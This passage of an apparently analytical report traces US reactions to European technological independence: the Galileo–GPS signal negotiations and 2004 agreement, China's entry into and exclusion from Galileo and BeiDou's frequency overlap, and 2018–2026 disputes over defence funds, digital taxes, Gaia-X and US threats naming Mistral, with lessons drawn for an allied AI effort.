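| Galileo open signal, European position in January 2004, BOC(1.5,1.5) | 0 to 3.1 |
| Galileo open signal, 2004 agreement, BOC(1,1) | 0 to 2.0 |

Galileo could also interfere with the military GPS signal by accident, but this risk was easier to manage. European engineers calculated that Galileo would weaken the military signal by less than 0.2 decibels, or about 5%, and careful design could reduce that further. But if the two signals overlapped, it would be impossible to jam one without jamming the other, even if they did not interfere with each other in peacetime.

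The Commission chose these frequencies because spectrum was scarce, the M-code's design performed well, and international rules let Galileo use the same frequencies as long as it did not disturb GPS. The Commission also promised strict control of the secure receivers, including registering each user by name. The United States had given a dozen non-NATO countries and civilian agencies some access to its existing military code, so it was already running a similar risk.

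Some Europeans, though, saw the difficulty of jamming the secure signal as an advantage. Aviation Today's *The Issues Orbiting Galileo* (2003) reported that some of Galileo's backers wanted the overlay so that nobody could jam Galileo without also jamming the M-code. Lindström and Gasparini confirm that the Commission objected to an alternative, BOC(14,2), partly because the United States could have jammed it unilaterally. The American worry was therefore more than a pretext. Washington wanted to be able to deny satellite navigation to anyone in a war zone, which conflicted with Europe's aim of having a service that the United States could not block.

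### Pressure before the funding vote

On 1 December 2001, days before EU transport ministers met to discuss Galileo's funding, the US deputy secretary of defense, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to EU defence ministers. The letter became public on 18 December, and Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) carries the AFP news agency's account. Wolfowitz argued that NATO had an interest in keeping Galileo out of the M-code's spectrum, asked whether the EU planned military features, and urged the ministers to pass his concerns on to their transport colleagues. Lindström and Gasparini write that he also recommended against deploying Galileo. In the passages AFP quoted, which are milder, he objected to the spectrum overlap and expressed confidence that "acceptable solutions can be found".

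In its information note of January 2002, the Commission agreed that solutions were possible but said the timing of Wolfowitz's letter gave the impression that its main purpose was to "safeguard the world monopoly on secure navigation services". The Commission also complained that the Americans were avoiding further talks until they could see whether Galileo would go ahead.

Galileo was already in trouble for reasons that had little to do with Washington. In December 2001, The Independent reported that Britain, Germany, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed the funding. The EU transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, warned that without a decision by the end of the year, "you can say goodbye to Galileo". EU leaders postponed the decision to March anyway, and she began looking at other uses for the money. Dombey (2002) reported in the Financial Times that on 7 February 2002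 the Commission failed to persuade doubting governments that Galileo would make commercial sense, and that the European Parliament voted against the Commission's plan for running the project.

American officials also attacked the economics. Agence Europe's *United States continues to attack Galileo* (2002) recounts a video conference in which Ralph Braibanti, the State Department official who later led the negotiations, told Spanish journalists that Galileo was pointless because GPS was free. He also predicted, correctly, that it would cost at least twice the Commission's figure of €3.25 billion. On 7 March the US State Department said in *U.S. Global Positioning System And European Galileo System* (2002) that Washington saw "no compelling need" for the European system, but offered to cooperate if Europe went ahead.

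Europe went ahead with Galileo on 26 March 2002, when the transport ministers approved €450 million for development, on top of €100 million already authorised (RFE/RL, 2002). The European Space Agency (ESA) was to contribute another €550 million. The holdouts had settled for budgetary concessions that did not deal with the M-code. European Sources Online's *Transport Council gives the go ahead to Galileo, March 2002* (2002) explains that Germany insisted on taking any extra costs from transport and research budgets, while Britain wanted private companies kept out until after a tender.

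The American tone changed within three days. Times Higher Education's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* (2002) reported that the US mission to the EU now stressed that the decision had always been Europe's to make and that Washington wanted the two systems to work together.

### From acceptance to agreement

Lewis describes three stages in the American position. Officials first argued that an improved GPS would make Galileo unnecessary. They then tried to co-opt the project by proposing that Galileo, if Europe insisted on it, should be a subordinate part of GPS. Later they accepted two independent systems and concentrated on making them compatible. Washington had a precedent for the second position in Japan, which had agreed in 1998 to cooperate on a regional system that would supplement GPS where reception was poor. Galileo was harder to fit into such an arrangement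 because it would be global and would not need GPS.

By the summer of 2003 American diplomats were describing Galileo as settled. US Embassy Rome's *Galileo*, a confidential cable of August 2003, records a meeting on 16 July between Braibanti and Gianfranco Aragona, a senior official at the Italian foreign ministry. Braibanti told him that the United States accepted Galileo "as a reality" but could not accept the overlay. Italy's defence minister, Antonio Martino, who thought Galileo a huge waste of money, had not heard that the American position had changed.

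The cable also describes an attempt to divide the Europeans. The delegation had gone to Rome hoping Italy would press the Commission to give way. One American suggested to Aragona that France wanted the overlay so it could sell reliable precision weapons abroad. Aragona replied that the negotiations belonged to the Commission and refused to move them to NATO, where the United States would have had more influence. The embassy concluded that "peeling" Italy away from the Commission would be difficult. Washington had stopped opposing Galileo by then, but it was still trying to negotiate with the Europeans separately.

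Braibanti thought Europe was beginning to see the direct overlay as a bad idea, but the Commission was considering BOC(2,2) for the open signal, which would partly overlap the M-code, the American military signal. The Commission had suggested using filters to reduce the damage or moving the M-code. American analysts thought neither was likely to work.

In January 2004 the US State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004) described a historic opportunity to create "independent, cooperative systems", but talks in Washington at the end of the month broke down over the open signal. DW's *Frequency Plan Puts Galileo on Collision Course with GPS* (2004) reported that Europe wanted BOC(1.5,1.5) and the United States wanted BOC(1,1). De Palacio argued that emergency calls, aircraft guidance and navigation in cities needed the more precise European signal. Charles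 Ries, a State Department official, had warned that ignoring the American plan could be "highly corrosive to the transatlantic relationship".

A wider signal generally allows more precise measurements, but an army has to jam more of the band to block it. BOC(2,2) left a gap of about 1 MHz between the open signal's main energy and the M-code, BOC(1.5,1.5) about 2 MHz, and BOC(1,1) about 3 MHz. By 2004 the choice was between a fairly small loss of precision and a fairly small loss of military convenience, and the two sides reached an outline deal before the end of February.

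Europe accepted BOC(1,1), and the United States promised to use the same design for a new civilian signal on its next generation of satellites, GPS III. Europe also moved its secure signal outwards to BOC(15,2.5), which is strongest about 15.3 MHz from the centre frequency, where the M-code's strength falls to zero. The two still overlap slightly, but American forces could now jam Galileo's secure signal and keep most of their own signal.

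### The terms of June 2004

Colin Powell, de Palacio and the Irish foreign minister, Brian Cowen, signed the agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2008) reproduces the full text. Each side kept and paid for its own system. The signals had to be compatible, except locally in areas of military operations. Civilian receivers should be able to use both systems together as far as possible.

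An annex fixed the signal designs. A side that wants to change its own must notify the other, which has three months to raise concerns and can oppose the change only on grounds of national security or radio interference. The rule applies equally to GPS and Galileo. Washington gained a say over Galileo's future signals, though no power to switch Galileo off, and gave Europe a similar say over future GPS signals.

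Washington accepted the Commission as a negotiating partner before it was willing to share secrets with it. The security criteria are classified, and the agreement restricted them to the United States and to member states that had signed military secrecy agreements with it. Cleared Commission officials could initially see or hear only one of the three documents without further arrangements.

American companies had a separate worry about Galileo's paid services, which were supposed to earn money for its private operator. Lewis thought the EU might require airlines to use them if revenue fell short. The agreement bans disguised trade barriers and entitles manufacturers on both sides to the technical information they need. It only obliges the two sides to consult before making their own systems compulsory, although AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*, a report in an aviation trade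 paper, claimed that neither would do so.

### The joint signal of 2007

Some European engineers were unhappy with BOC(1,1), and the agreement committed both sides to keep improving it. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, a first-hand account by one of the European experts, describes how his team had a computer search combinations of signals for more than a day. The best result put ten elevenths of the power into BOC(1,1) and the rest into BOC(6,1), whose power lies further from the centre frequency. Under test conditions, the new design, MBOC, cut the typical tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6.

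In 2005 he invited American engineers to Munich for an informal workshop, without minutes or Commission officials. It was planned for a week, but the Americans agreed after the first day, even though BOC(6,1) puts a little energy on the inner edge of the M-code. The two sides had spent years agreeing how to calculate interference, so a specific proposal with a small, measurable effect was much easier to accept.

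A joint US-EU working group adopted the MBOC signal design in 2006. Inside GNSS's *Galileo's New PPP* reports that the EU's navigation agency endorsed it on 2 July 2007, and the two sides announced the final design later that month. Two British engineers then patented the idea on behalf of the UK defence ministry, and a company began asking receiver makers for royalties. Britain and the European Commission settled the dispute some years later.

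Washington came closest to bandwagoning when it adopted a signal that European engineers had designed, but it did so as part of a bargain and did not join or fund Galileo. American users still gained from Galileo, because a receiver that picks up more satellites is more reliable, especially between tall buildings.

### What changed Washington's mind

In *Galileo*, a doctoral dissertation on the programme's survival, Gleason (2009) identifies economic, military and political reasons for the initial American opposition. The system would end a commercial monopoly, complicate warfare and perhaps weaken NATO by making Europe more independent. The 2004 agreement dealt with the military problem and much of the economic one. It did nothing about the political one, so Washington must have decided to tolerate more European independence.

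Both sides already believed in December 2001 and January 2002 that a technical solution existed, but they lacked a reason to look for it seriously. The solution therefore doesn't explain the agreement by itself, even though the agreement followed soon after it. If the Commission was right that the Americans were waiting to see whether Galileo would survive, waiting made sense, because the project might have collapsed before they had to concede anything.

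Europe's commitment to the project therefore probably mattered more. Washington first softened its position days after the funding vote, and Lewis dates the recognition that it couldn't stop Galileo to 2003. Europe's commitment was not yet settled in December 2002, when ESA announced in *Galileo* (2002) that Germany and Spain had blocked the agency's participation, after Germany and Italy had fought for months over industrial leadership. ESA's members resolved the dispute in May 2003, two months before Braibanti's visit to Rome. This timing is consistent with the settlement having caused Washington's change, although no American document confirms that it did.

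Allied unity played a smaller part. Six governments had opposed the funding in December 2001, so the Europeans were divided when American pressure was greatest. Lewis thinks the Pentagon was wrong to focus its pressure on European defence ministries, most of which have little influence over civilian projects, and that its approach may have backfired. Once negotiations started, however, the member states left them to the Commission, so Washington could not get a better deal by going to a single government such as Italy's.

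On 18 December 2001, the day the Wolfowitz letter became public, President Jacques Chirac warned that Europe might become a "vassal" of the United States. Lewis presents the warning as a plea for Galileo, but according to Agence Europe (2001), Chirac was complaining about Europe's space spending in general, in a speech that also stressed Galileo's strategic importance. The speech is good evidence of French motives and gives some idea of how strongly Paris felt, but it can't have had much immediate effect on Washington, which continued to oppose Galileo for months afterwards.

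Europe also had two advantages that an allied AI pole might lack. It could have put its signal over the M-code without American permission, which gave Washington a reason to bargain. And Lewis judged that Europe could build navigation satellites without American technology. But AIN reported that Washington had supplied atomic clocks as part of an undisclosed trade, and the agreement promises quick handling of export licences. Some American parts may have helped, but Galileo depended on them less than a frontier AI project would depend on American chips.

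Until March 2002, Washington mostly obstructed Galileo, by lobbying rather than sanctions. It then tried to co-opt Galileo as part of GPS, and by 2003 it was negotiating over an independent system. This sequence took about five years from the project's approval, whereas governments were still arguing over Airbus after fifty. Moving a signal by a few megahertz can solve the problem permanently, but each new aircraft can restart a dispute over subsidies.

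### Did Galileo speed up GPS?

The best evidence that Galileo influenced American policy is the early end of selective availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal. In March 1996, before Europe had decided to study an independent system, President Clinton committed the United States to ending the practice by 2006. He ended it in May 2000, up to six years early. Lewis attributes the early date partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo, because officials feared that degrading the signal encouraged other countries to build their own systems. Clinton publicly said the decision was for civilian users. Many of them had already found ways to correct the error, so the policy was also losing its military value. Galileo probably helped to bring forward a change that the United States had already planned.

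The evidence that Galileo prompted the new civilian GPS signals is weaker. Vice President Al Gore announced the second civilian signal in 1998 and the third in January 1999, while Europe was still studying what to build. GPS III was also under way before the European funding vote. In early March 2002, Route Fifty's *GPS, meet Galileo* (2002) reported that GPS would receive $1 billion over several years to launch the new satellites and improve the civilian signals. American officials cited these plans as an argument against Galileo, which gave them a reason to deliver on time, but they did not meet the schedule.

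| GPS improvement | First launch expected in 2003 | First launch |
|---|---|---|
| Second civilian signal | 2003 | September 2005 |
| Third civilian signal, on a regular series of satellites | 2008 | May 2010 |
| GPS III | 2011 | December 2018 |

Lindström and Gasparini gave these expected dates just as Washington was coming to accept Galileo. A Pentagon advisory group warned that the ground equipment the satellites needed was also late, and that the military could not control the new signals operationally until 2009 at the earliest, Inside GNSS reported. Lewis had noted in 2004 that the improvements were too slow and uncertain to make the argument against Galileo convincing. The US Air Force paid for GPS mainly to meet military needs, and a more accurate civilian competitor didn't change those needs much.

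Galileo was also late, so GPS had no working European rival during most of the years in which its own upgrades slipped. This reduced any competitive pressure. Via Satellite's *Galileo At A Crossroad* (2007) reported the Commission's finding that the programme was five years behind schedule and would not be deployed before 2014. The private consortium meant to run it failed to agree on terms, and the EU took over the cost.

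Galileo influenced the design of GPS III more than its schedule. The new satellites carry the civilian signal that the United States and the European Union agreed on in 2007. That September, the Pentagon announced that it would buy them without the equipment for selective availability, so that no later president could simply start degrading civilian signals again. It said it wanted to remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users around the world. Europeans had cited that uncertainty since the 1990s as a reason to build Galileo.

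## China and Galileo: from partner to competitor, 2003 to the 2010s

China joined Galileo while the United States was still arguing with the EU over the system's signals. Formal talks between China and the EU began on 28 March 2003, and they signed an agreement in Beijing on 30 October, at a ceremony attended by the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and the Commission's president, Romano Prodi. China pledged €200 million, according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher*. Within four years it had lost its place in Galileo's management and launched a satellite for a rival system, using frequencies that overlapped Europe's secure signal.

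### The bargain of 2003

China's pledge was about 6% of what the Commission then expected Galileo to cost. Europe also wanted Chinese customers. De Palacio, the transport commissioner, said in a Commission statement of October 2003 that the agreement would help to secure "European business interests". If Chinese vehicles and ships used Galileo, European companies could sell more equipment, and the system would be more likely to become a world standard. Europe had a political motive too. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) describes China's entry as a coup for President Chirac, who wanted a "multipolar" world with less American influence.

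China had long been wary of GPS. Its military feared that Washington might switch the system off in a crisis, according to AP's *China satellite navigation starts services to Asia* (2012). Galileo offered an alternative at a modest price, because China would spend most of its contribution at home. SpaceNews, a trade newspaper, reported in June 2006 that almost all of its €200 million contribution would go to ground installations in China and to building a Chinese navigation industry. China's cash deposit in Brussels was €5 million.

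That deposit bought a small stake in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the project's development. A Chinese state agency, the National Remote Sensing Center, joined it in October 2004. According to a Joint Undertaking statement in Times Higher Education, €70 million of the Chinese money was for development and €130 million for deployment, and three Chinese experts were working in the Brussels office. The first contracts for Chinese companies, in July 2005, included a land transport system and better navigation for fishing vessels. Taipei Times (2005) called the hoped-for result a worldwide standard. China also agreed to supply search-and-rescue equipment for four early satellites.

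The agreement promised China less than the ceremony suggested. The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) defines Galileo as a civil system with open, commercial and safety services. The definition omits the Public Regulated Service, the encrypted signal for governments. Cooperation on that service, or on the system's security features, would require a separate agreement. By contrast, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004) shows that the deal with Washington eight months later explicitly included the secure service as part of Galileo.

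China's place in the management was just as uncertain. Under the agreement, a Chinese member could join the Joint Undertaking, but the EU remained free to set the rules for any successor body. Chinese negotiators had signed a text that entitled China to neither the secure signal nor a permanent seat, though they may have expected to win both later.

### Washington's objections and the arms embargo

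American officials had worried for years about what Europe might do with Galileo. By February 2005 they were more concerned about China's part in it, according to Minder's Financial Times article *China's hunger for Galileo pinpoints US security fears*. President Bush was visiting Europe that week, and his main complaint was the EU's plan to lift its arms embargo on China.

The EU had imposed the embargo after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. France and Germany began pressing to lift it in late 2003, around the time of the Galileo agreement, so Americans tended to see the two as parts of one policy. Washington's case against lifting it was mainly about Taiwan. *U.S. Argues Against EU Lifting Arms Embargo Against China*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, quoted a report warning that faster Chinese military modernisation would affect stability in the Taiwan Strait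 and the safety of American personnel. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeatedly urged the Europeans to keep the ban. Members of Congress went further with bills that the Arms Control Association described as seeking to restrict transfers of American military technology to European countries that sold arms to China, and to stop the Pentagon from buying from them.

Some critics thought China's participation in Galileo subverted the embargo, including Richard North, an analyst at an anti-EU research group in London, who made the argument to the International Herald Tribune. The argument was weaker than it sounds for ordinary positioning, because Galileo's open signal would be free to everyone, including the Chinese army, whether or not China was a partner. But membership could teach China how to build such a system. Laurence Nardon, of the French Institute of International Relations,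 told VOA that this was the risk, but believed the EU had it under control.

The EU shelved its plan to lift the arms embargo on China in 2005. American pressure contributed, and so did the law China passed that March authorising force against Taiwan if it moved towards independence. Several European governments had doubts anyway. AFP's *US Doesnt Expect Quick EU Move On China Arms Embargo* (2005) lists Britain, Sweden, Belgium and Italy among the opponents. Beijing said it wanted respect from the EU and had no plans to buy European weapons.

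There is little evidence that Washington also forced China out of Galileo's management. The Europeans had reserved the secure signal in the 2003 text, before the campaign over the embargo reached its height, and China's participation did not stop Washington from signing its own agreement with the EU in June 2004. American pressure probably made European governments more cautious, but they had their own reasons to exclude China from management.

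### How China lost its seat

The Joint Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006. Its successor, the Galileo Supervisory Authority, would own the satellites and help oversee the secure signal, so the Europeans limited membership to themselves. EU transport ministers discussed China's position on 9 June 2006. "We cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority," one European official told SpaceNews afterwards. Israel, which had paid the same €5 million deposit, was also going to lose its stake, so the rule was general, although the officials were clearly thinking mostly about China.

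Money also played a part. While a private consortium was going to run Galileo, there was room for foreign commercial partners. Once the EU took over the cost in 2007, China's claim to a say weakened further. The European representative of China's main state space contractor said at a Brussels conference described in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited".

By the time the ministers met in June 2006, Chinese officials had told the Europeans that China intended to expand BeiDou, its small regional system, into a global constellation, then called Compass in English. Rainer Grohe, head of the Joint Undertaking, asked what this meant for Galileo. The Chinese replied that Galileo was commercial and Compass was military, so the two did not conflict. They also said they might put Compass's encrypted signal on top of Galileo's secure signal and the American M-code.

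### The frequency overlap

Europe had planned to do the same to the United States a few years earlier, before agreeing to move its signal. Now European forces would be unable to jam an enemy's BeiDou receivers without losing part of their own secure service.

BeiDou's signals overlap substantially with Galileo's secure signals, which are broadcast in two bands. In the band that Galileo shares with GPS, the lower half of the secure signal lies between 12.8 and 17.9 MHz below the middle of the band. BeiDou's second generation of satellites broadcasts a signal centred on 1,561.098 MHz, about 14.3 MHz below the middle, with most of its energy between 12.3 and 16.4 MHz below. That covers about 70% of the range used by the lower half of Galileo's signal. In the second band, BeiDou's signal is centred on 1,268.52 MHz, which is the middle of the lower half of Galileo's secure signal.

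International radio rules were not designed for this problem, although Europe hoped they would help. A government that wants frequencies for a satellite system first notifies the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio. It then has seven years to bring the frequencies into use, or the claim lapses. ITU's *Application of Nos.11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2006) lists six Compass networks, including one called COMPASS-M, that China had filed for on 17 April 2000 and had to bring into use by 17 April 2007. China launched its first Compass satellite into medium orbit, which GPS and Galileo also use, on 13 April 2007, four days before the deadline. The satellite was transmitting on three frequencies within days, according to Inside GNSS's *Compass MEO Satellite Signals*, and French engineers measured signals that overlapped those of GPS and Galileo.

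Europe had done much the same with its first test satellite, launched in December 2005 partly to secure Galileo's claims before they expired. The ITU's list includes French filings for Galileo dated between 11 April and 3 June 2000, some a few days before China's and others a few weeks after. The list covers only claims that were due to expire in early 2007, so Europe may have had older ones.

The order of filing mattered little. SpaceNews explained in October 2012 that the ITU applies its first-come, first-served rule when one system interferes with another, and neither side was alleging interference. The EU wanted to be able to jam BeiDou without harming Galileo, and no ITU rule protects that ability. According to ITU slides from 2016, formal coordination between navigation systems applied only to filings made after 1 January 2005. For other systems, the ITU asks governments in a resolution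 to take "all practicable steps" to resolve compatibility with each other. China's filing gave it the right to transmit, and as long as it caused no interference, it had to talk to the Europeans but did not have to change frequencies.

China used that freedom at a meeting in California in December 2008, where it settled some minor issues with the United States but would not change its frequencies for Europe, according to a commentary in The Space Review. In March 2009 a Chinese official told a conference in Munich that China hoped for an agreement before its next launch but could not wait for one. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Christian Science Monitor that Europe would have to offer "good enough compensation", and that China would not trade the frequency at all if it had unique military advantages.

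China and the United States completed their frequency coordination in 2010, according to a later joint statement in Inside GNSS. BeiDou's signal overlaps only the outer edge of the M-code in the main band, which probably made the American problem easier to solve than the European one.

At a summit in September 2012, the EU and China agreed to discuss the frequency overlap in December, within the ITU's framework. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the agency could do little more than provide a room. By then China had 11 working satellites and Europe had two, with two more about to launch, so a redesign would have been expensive for both. One industry official suggested making the European signal more powerful but pointed out that China would do the same. BeiDou's third generation kept both of China's older frequencies, though it added a civilian signal that is easier to use together with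 GPS and Galileo.

### Did exclusion speed up BeiDou?

One reading is that China joined a rival to the American GPS in good faith but was shut out, so it sped up its own system. Eric Hagt, a space analyst in Washington, said in 2009 that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". Shen said that Chinese people felt they "were not treated equally". The other reading is that China had always planned its own system and used Galileo to learn how to build one. The 2013 Reuters investigation *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* concluded that China had "essentially piggybacked" on the European project.

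The dates are more useful than the opinions.

| Date | China's position in Galileo | BeiDou |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | None | China files for six Compass networks |
| October 2003 | Signs the agreement | Three regional satellites in orbit |
| 2004 | Joins the Joint Undertaking | Work begins on the second generation |
| June 2006 | EU ministers lean towards exclusion | Officials reveal plans for a global system |
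| End of 2006 | Stake expires | First medium-orbit satellite nearly ready |
| April 2007 | No governing role | First medium-orbit launch |
| April 2009 | No governing role | Second launch of the new generation |
| December 2012 | No governing role | Regional service opens |

China was clearly going to build its own system. Scientists and officers had argued for one since the 1980s (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014, *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*). Leaders resisted at first because GPS was free and the human spaceflight programme needed the money. As the economy grew, the money became available, and leaders came to believe China had to depend less on foreign technology. The 2003 agreement recognised the "advanced state" of China's work on satellite navigation.

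The April 2000 filing is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments often claim frequencies they never use. But China was already buying 18 to 20 atomic clocks for the new satellites in 2006, and the ten months between the ministers' meeting and the April 2007 launch were too short to design and build the satellite. The ITU's deadline is a simpler explanation for the launch date.

China did not hurry immediately afterwards either. Two years passed before the next launch, and most of the satellites went up between 2010 and 2012. Technical trouble may explain the delay, because electromagnetic interference threatened the whole programme in 2007 and the first satellite had problems with its clocks. The faster pace from 2010 fits Hagt's claim, but it fits equally well with engineers having solved those problems and the government having more money. China may have accelerated the programme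 in response to Europe, but this is unproven without a Chinese planning document that moved a deadline forward after June 2006 and gave the exclusion as the reason.

There is better evidence that China learned from Europe, but it does not show that China joined in order to learn. The most important example is atomic clocks, which China bought from Temex, a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. The Swiss authorities approved the export. The clocks were about a third as accurate as Galileo's clocks of the same type. Temex could not sell the most accurate European clocks without permission from the European Space Agency, which owned them. Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that China had copied the Swiss technology, though they could not rule it out. China could have bought the same clocks without joining Galileo. The contracts and the training centre in Beijing presumably taught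 Chinese engineers something about signals and receivers, but that was the stated purpose of the partnership.

BeiDou would probably have existed in some form whatever Europe did, but exclusion from Galileo most likely made China less willing to accommodate the Europeans. The timing fits even this explanation poorly, because China raised the idea of overlapping Galileo's signals before its stake had expired. Several European officials suspected that China was threatening the overlap to win access to Galileo's secure signal. Revenge also doesn't explain why China proposed to overlap the American M-code. A military desire for signals that others could not easily jam explains both overlaps, and exclusion then left China with one less reason to give up such signals.

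China's conduct from 2003 to 2006 counts as bandwagoning, because China joined and put money into a project whose terms the Europeans had set. Its later use of overlapping frequencies harmed Galileo's prospects. The private consortium needed €600 million a year and had expected about a fifth of its revenue, or some €120 million, to come from governments using the secure signal. The overlap made that income less certain, but it doesn't qualify as obstruction without better evidence that Beijing wanted to weaken Galileo.

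The case suggests that Beijing might welcome an allied AI pole as long as it expected some access to the technology, and become harder to negotiate with if the members refused. One partnership, with a country already developing its own alternative, can't support a much stronger conclusion. The members would have good reasons to refuse access, since sharing an advanced model with China would raise the same worry about know-how that Galileo did, and Washington would probably object sooner than it did over Galileo.

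## Washington and Europe's drive for technological sovereignty, 2018 to 2026

Technological sovereignty means control over the technologies a state or region depends on. Europe had pursued it through Airbus and Galileo, and from about 2018 the EU also did so through general rules on public money, government data and the conduct of large technology companies. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a common fund for defence research and a tax on digital companies. Washington objected to both and threatened to retaliate.

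### The defence letter of May 2019

The European Defence Fund pays companies from several EU countries to develop military equipment together. Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a 2017 framework under which EU governments run joint military projects. In the spring of 2019 the EU was still deciding how far foreign companies and governments could take part. American arms makers sold heavily in Europe and wanted to compete for the fund's proposed $14 billion.

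On 1 May 2019 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, and Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, wrote to Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief. They supported the European initiatives in general but wanted significant changes to the draft rules, according to Breaking Defense's *State, DoD Letter Warns European Union to Open Defense Contracts, Or Else* (2019). Emmott (2019) reported for Reuters that they called the proposed limits on outsiders "poison pills". They added that Europeans would not welcome similar American restrictions and that Washington "would not relish having to consider them".

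Mogherini replied at a press conference two weeks later that the EU remained open to working with the United States, but that the fund and PESCO were mainly internal European matters, according to Defense News' *European Union rejects US claims to internal defense coffers* (2019). She also pointed out that American companies won about 81% of international defence contracts in Europe. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists a formal reply from two senior officials on 16 May. Lord continued to object, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her calling PESCO's limit a "large concern" across the US government.

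The EU kept most of the limits. The 2021 regulation that set up the fund gave it about €8 billion for seven years and reserved the money for companies that outsiders do not control. An American company's European subsidiary can take part only if its host government approves guarantees that the parent cannot obtain sensitive information or restrict the use of the results. The second guarantee is aimed at American export controls like those that gave Washington a say over CFM's sales to China.

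PESCO turned out to be more open. Rules adopted in November 2020 allow a non-EU country to join individual projects if it shares the EU's values, contributes something substantial and does not make the project dependent on that country. In May 2021 the EU admitted the United States, Canada and Norway to Military Mobility, a Dutch-led project to cut the paperwork and improve the roads and bridges that slow troops crossing Europe.

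Washington therefore joined a European project on terms that Europeans had set. This is a modest example of bandwagoning, since the project develops no weapons and American forces are among the main users of those roads. The letter probably had limited influence on the new rules, because Britain's departure from the EU had given several governments their own reason to admit outsiders. Washington did not carry out its threat to restrict European arms makers.

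### Digital taxes, 2019 to 2021

The Commission's proposed digital tax needed the approval of every EU government, and several of them blocked it. In July 2019 France went ahead alone with a 3% tax on the French revenue of large online advertising and marketplace businesses. France taxed revenue instead of profit because these companies book much of their profit in low-tax countries. Most of the liable companies were American, although the law did not mention nationality.

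USTR opened a Section 301 case the same month. In December it concluded that the tax was discriminatory and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French goods, including champagne. It set the rate at 25% in July 2020 but suspended the tariffs immediately to allow talks, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In June 2021 it did the same to six other countries with such taxes, among them Britain, Italy and Spain.

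The United States and five European governments announced a compromise on 21 October 2021 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*). The Europeans could keep their digital services taxes until a new global system gave countries a share of the tax on the largest multinationals. The five governments would then credit companies for part of the tax paid in the meantime. USTR closed the European cases that November, and the tariffs never took effect.

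Negotiations on the global system have stalled, so France still collects its digital tax, according to the Tax Foundation (2026), an American think tank. After threatening tariffs for more than two years, Washington ended up tolerating the tax. It had more success in Brussels, where the Commission postponed a planned EU-wide levy in July 2021 while the global talks continued. In June 2025 Canada, a likely member of an allied AI pole, dropped its own digital tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

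### Gaia-X: co-opted or just open?

Germany announced Gaia-X in 2019, and France soon joined. It was an association that wrote common standards and labels so that customers could combine services from different providers and move their data between them, though the press often called it a European cloud. Its 22 founding members were French and German organisations. They then admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Palantir, and China's Alibaba and Huawei, but reserved board seats for companies headquartered in Europe.

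Scaleway, a French cloud company and one of the founders, announced in November 2021 that it would leave. Its chief executive complained that the association had become slow and was strengthening the companies that already dominated the market. Large foreign members could send more engineers to the technical working groups than a small European provider could.

Even so, Europeans themselves chose compatibility over independence, though some of them regretted it, so "co-opting" does not describe what the US government did. Europeans wrote the admission rules, and they had a practical reason to be generous, since most of their customers already used American clouds and would have had little use for a standard that excluded those clouds. Chinese companies joined on the same terms, so open membership is no better evidence that Washington captured Gaia-X than that Beijing did.

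The choice did little for European providers. Their share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% by 2022, according to Commission figures cited in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Washington had little reason to obstruct a scheme that left American companies gaining ground.

### The threat that named Mistral

Under the second Trump administration, the dispute spread from taxes to the EU's platform rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms can favour their own services, while the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and transparency. American officials dislike the European habit of regulating before anyone has shown harm, according to *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, a spring 2026 analysis by the law firm Steptoe.

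The Hill reported that in August 2025 Trump threatened countries that had "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes with extra tariffs and limits on chip sales. The chip threat got less attention in Europe than the tariffs, but it would be far more serious for an allied AI pole, because AI laboratories need chips and could survive tariffs on goods such as wine.

By December Washington was also refusing to lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU relaxed some of its digital rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied in an interview, "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Government, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025). Earlier that month the EU had fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million.

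USTR then published a list of European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including the delivery company DHL, the software maker SAP, Spotify and Mistral, France's leading AI developer (Fortune, 2025). The complaint was that these companies "operate freely" in America while Europe penalised American ones (The Jakarta Post, *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson answered that EU tech rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" (TechInformed, *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers after EU fines*).

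Mistral's inclusion is weak evidence that Washington was targeting European AI. The list also included Publicis, an advertising group, and Amadeus, a travel-booking company, and USTR did not complain about Mistral's models or funding. The companies were useful targets because they had American sales to lose. But a restriction would affect Mistral in the same way whatever the reason for it, and Mistral's American customers now had reason to worry about a dispute in which the company had played no part.

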